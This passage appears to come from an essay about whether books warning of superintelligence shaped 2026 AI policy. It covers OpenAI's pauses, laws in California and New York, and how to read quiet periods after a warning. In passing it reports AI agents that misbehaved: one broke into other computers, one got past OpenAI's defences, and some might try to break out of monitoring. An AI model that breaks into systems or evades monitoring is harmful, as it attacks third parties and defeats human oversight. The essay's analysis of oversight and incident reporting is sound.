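The word "working" overstates the progress in several rows. An agent got past OpenAI's defences again a month after the company announced them, and the Commission has so far used its power only to ask questions. The delay listed for New York also leaves out the time the legislature spent on the bill before passing it.

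Companies respond much faster than governments because they can change their own systems without a vote, but they also have the weakest reason to make changes that cost them money. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, a rate that gives more than fiftyfold growth in 23 months. A two-week pause hardly narrows the gap, since OpenAI would have needed about fifty of them to give California's lawmakers the 23 months they took.

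Laws that are slow to arrive can still be useful. California's and New York's AI laws mostly require companies to assess risks and report incidents, which makes sense whatever the models can do by the time the laws take effect. The drawback is that such laws give the state information long before any control.

Governments can also act quickly on easy tasks, such as changing terminology. In September 2026, Trump issued an executive order that led federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By 19 October, the Census Bureau had reworded its business survey to ask about "virtual SI agents for customer service". The new term covers existing AI, which a quarter of American businesses already use.

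### Did the books help to cause the changes?

If the books persuaded people to prepare, society adapted partly because of the forecasts that Brooks criticised. The books most clearly influenced the people who built the AI industry. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Both helped found OpenAI that December. Altman later credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

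This is good evidence for Farrell's suspicion that such ideas encouraged the industry. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted people to be careful, but some of their most attentive readers concluded that careful people should build superintelligence first.

The books also influenced the campaign to slow AI down. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited books by Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, but no major laboratory stopped. In 2026, OpenAI paused twice within a few months, both times after its agents had misbehaved.

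Books as well as incidents may have contributed to the August pause. The pause had two causes, the break-in and OpenAI's early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that framework before it had any model to apply it to. Years of argument about dangerous AI probably helped persuade the company that it needed one, though nobody can say how much.

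Politicians' use of the books' vocabulary is most of the evidence that the books have influenced them. Brad Sherman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a hearing, but a proposed federal law is closer to a policy response. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965, and writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky kept writing about it. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares ask.

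Congress might have taken up the subject even without the books. More than two dozen members of the House have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and they had break-ins and an angry electorate to think about. The books more plausibly affected what lawmakers proposed once they had decided to act. Even when the government borrows a word, it can mean little by it. "Superintelligence" owes much of its popularity to Bostrom, and the US Census Bureau now uses it in a questionnaire for software that writes advertisements.

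### Why a heeded warning can look mistaken

If people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the person who predicted it looks foolish. Programmers warned in the 1990s that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

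A calculation shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is sound. If it is sound, there is a 60% chance of disaster within ten years when nobody acts, and a 5% chance when people take precautions. If it is unsound, there will be no disaster either way. Ten quiet years without precautions should lower her confidence to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%.$$

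If people did take precautions, ten quiet years should lower it only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 49\%.$$

In the second case, she has learned almost nothing about whether the warning was sound.

This reasoning can excuse any failed prediction, since whoever made it can always claim that people listened. One check is to look at what happened where people didn't listen. Italy spent far less than the United States on preparing its computers for 2000 and had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. Similarly, if an AI laboratory with weak monitoring ran agents as capable as those at other laboratories for years, and honest inspectors found no attempts to break out, the warnings about such agents would look exaggerated. No such comparison is possible for extinction, because there is only one humanity.

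Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, so events before then can neither refute nor confirm their prediction, however many AI agents misbehave.

Outsiders can learn more from near misses than from years without incidents. If an alarm stops an agent that was trying to break into another company's computers, they learn that the danger was real and that the precaution worked. If thousands of alarms all turn out to be false, they learn that either the danger was smaller than people feared or the alarms were detecting the wrong thing. To tell these apart, outsiders need the records of individual alarms, including those from agents that no customer has used. A law that covers only serious incidents would let companies keep most of those records private.
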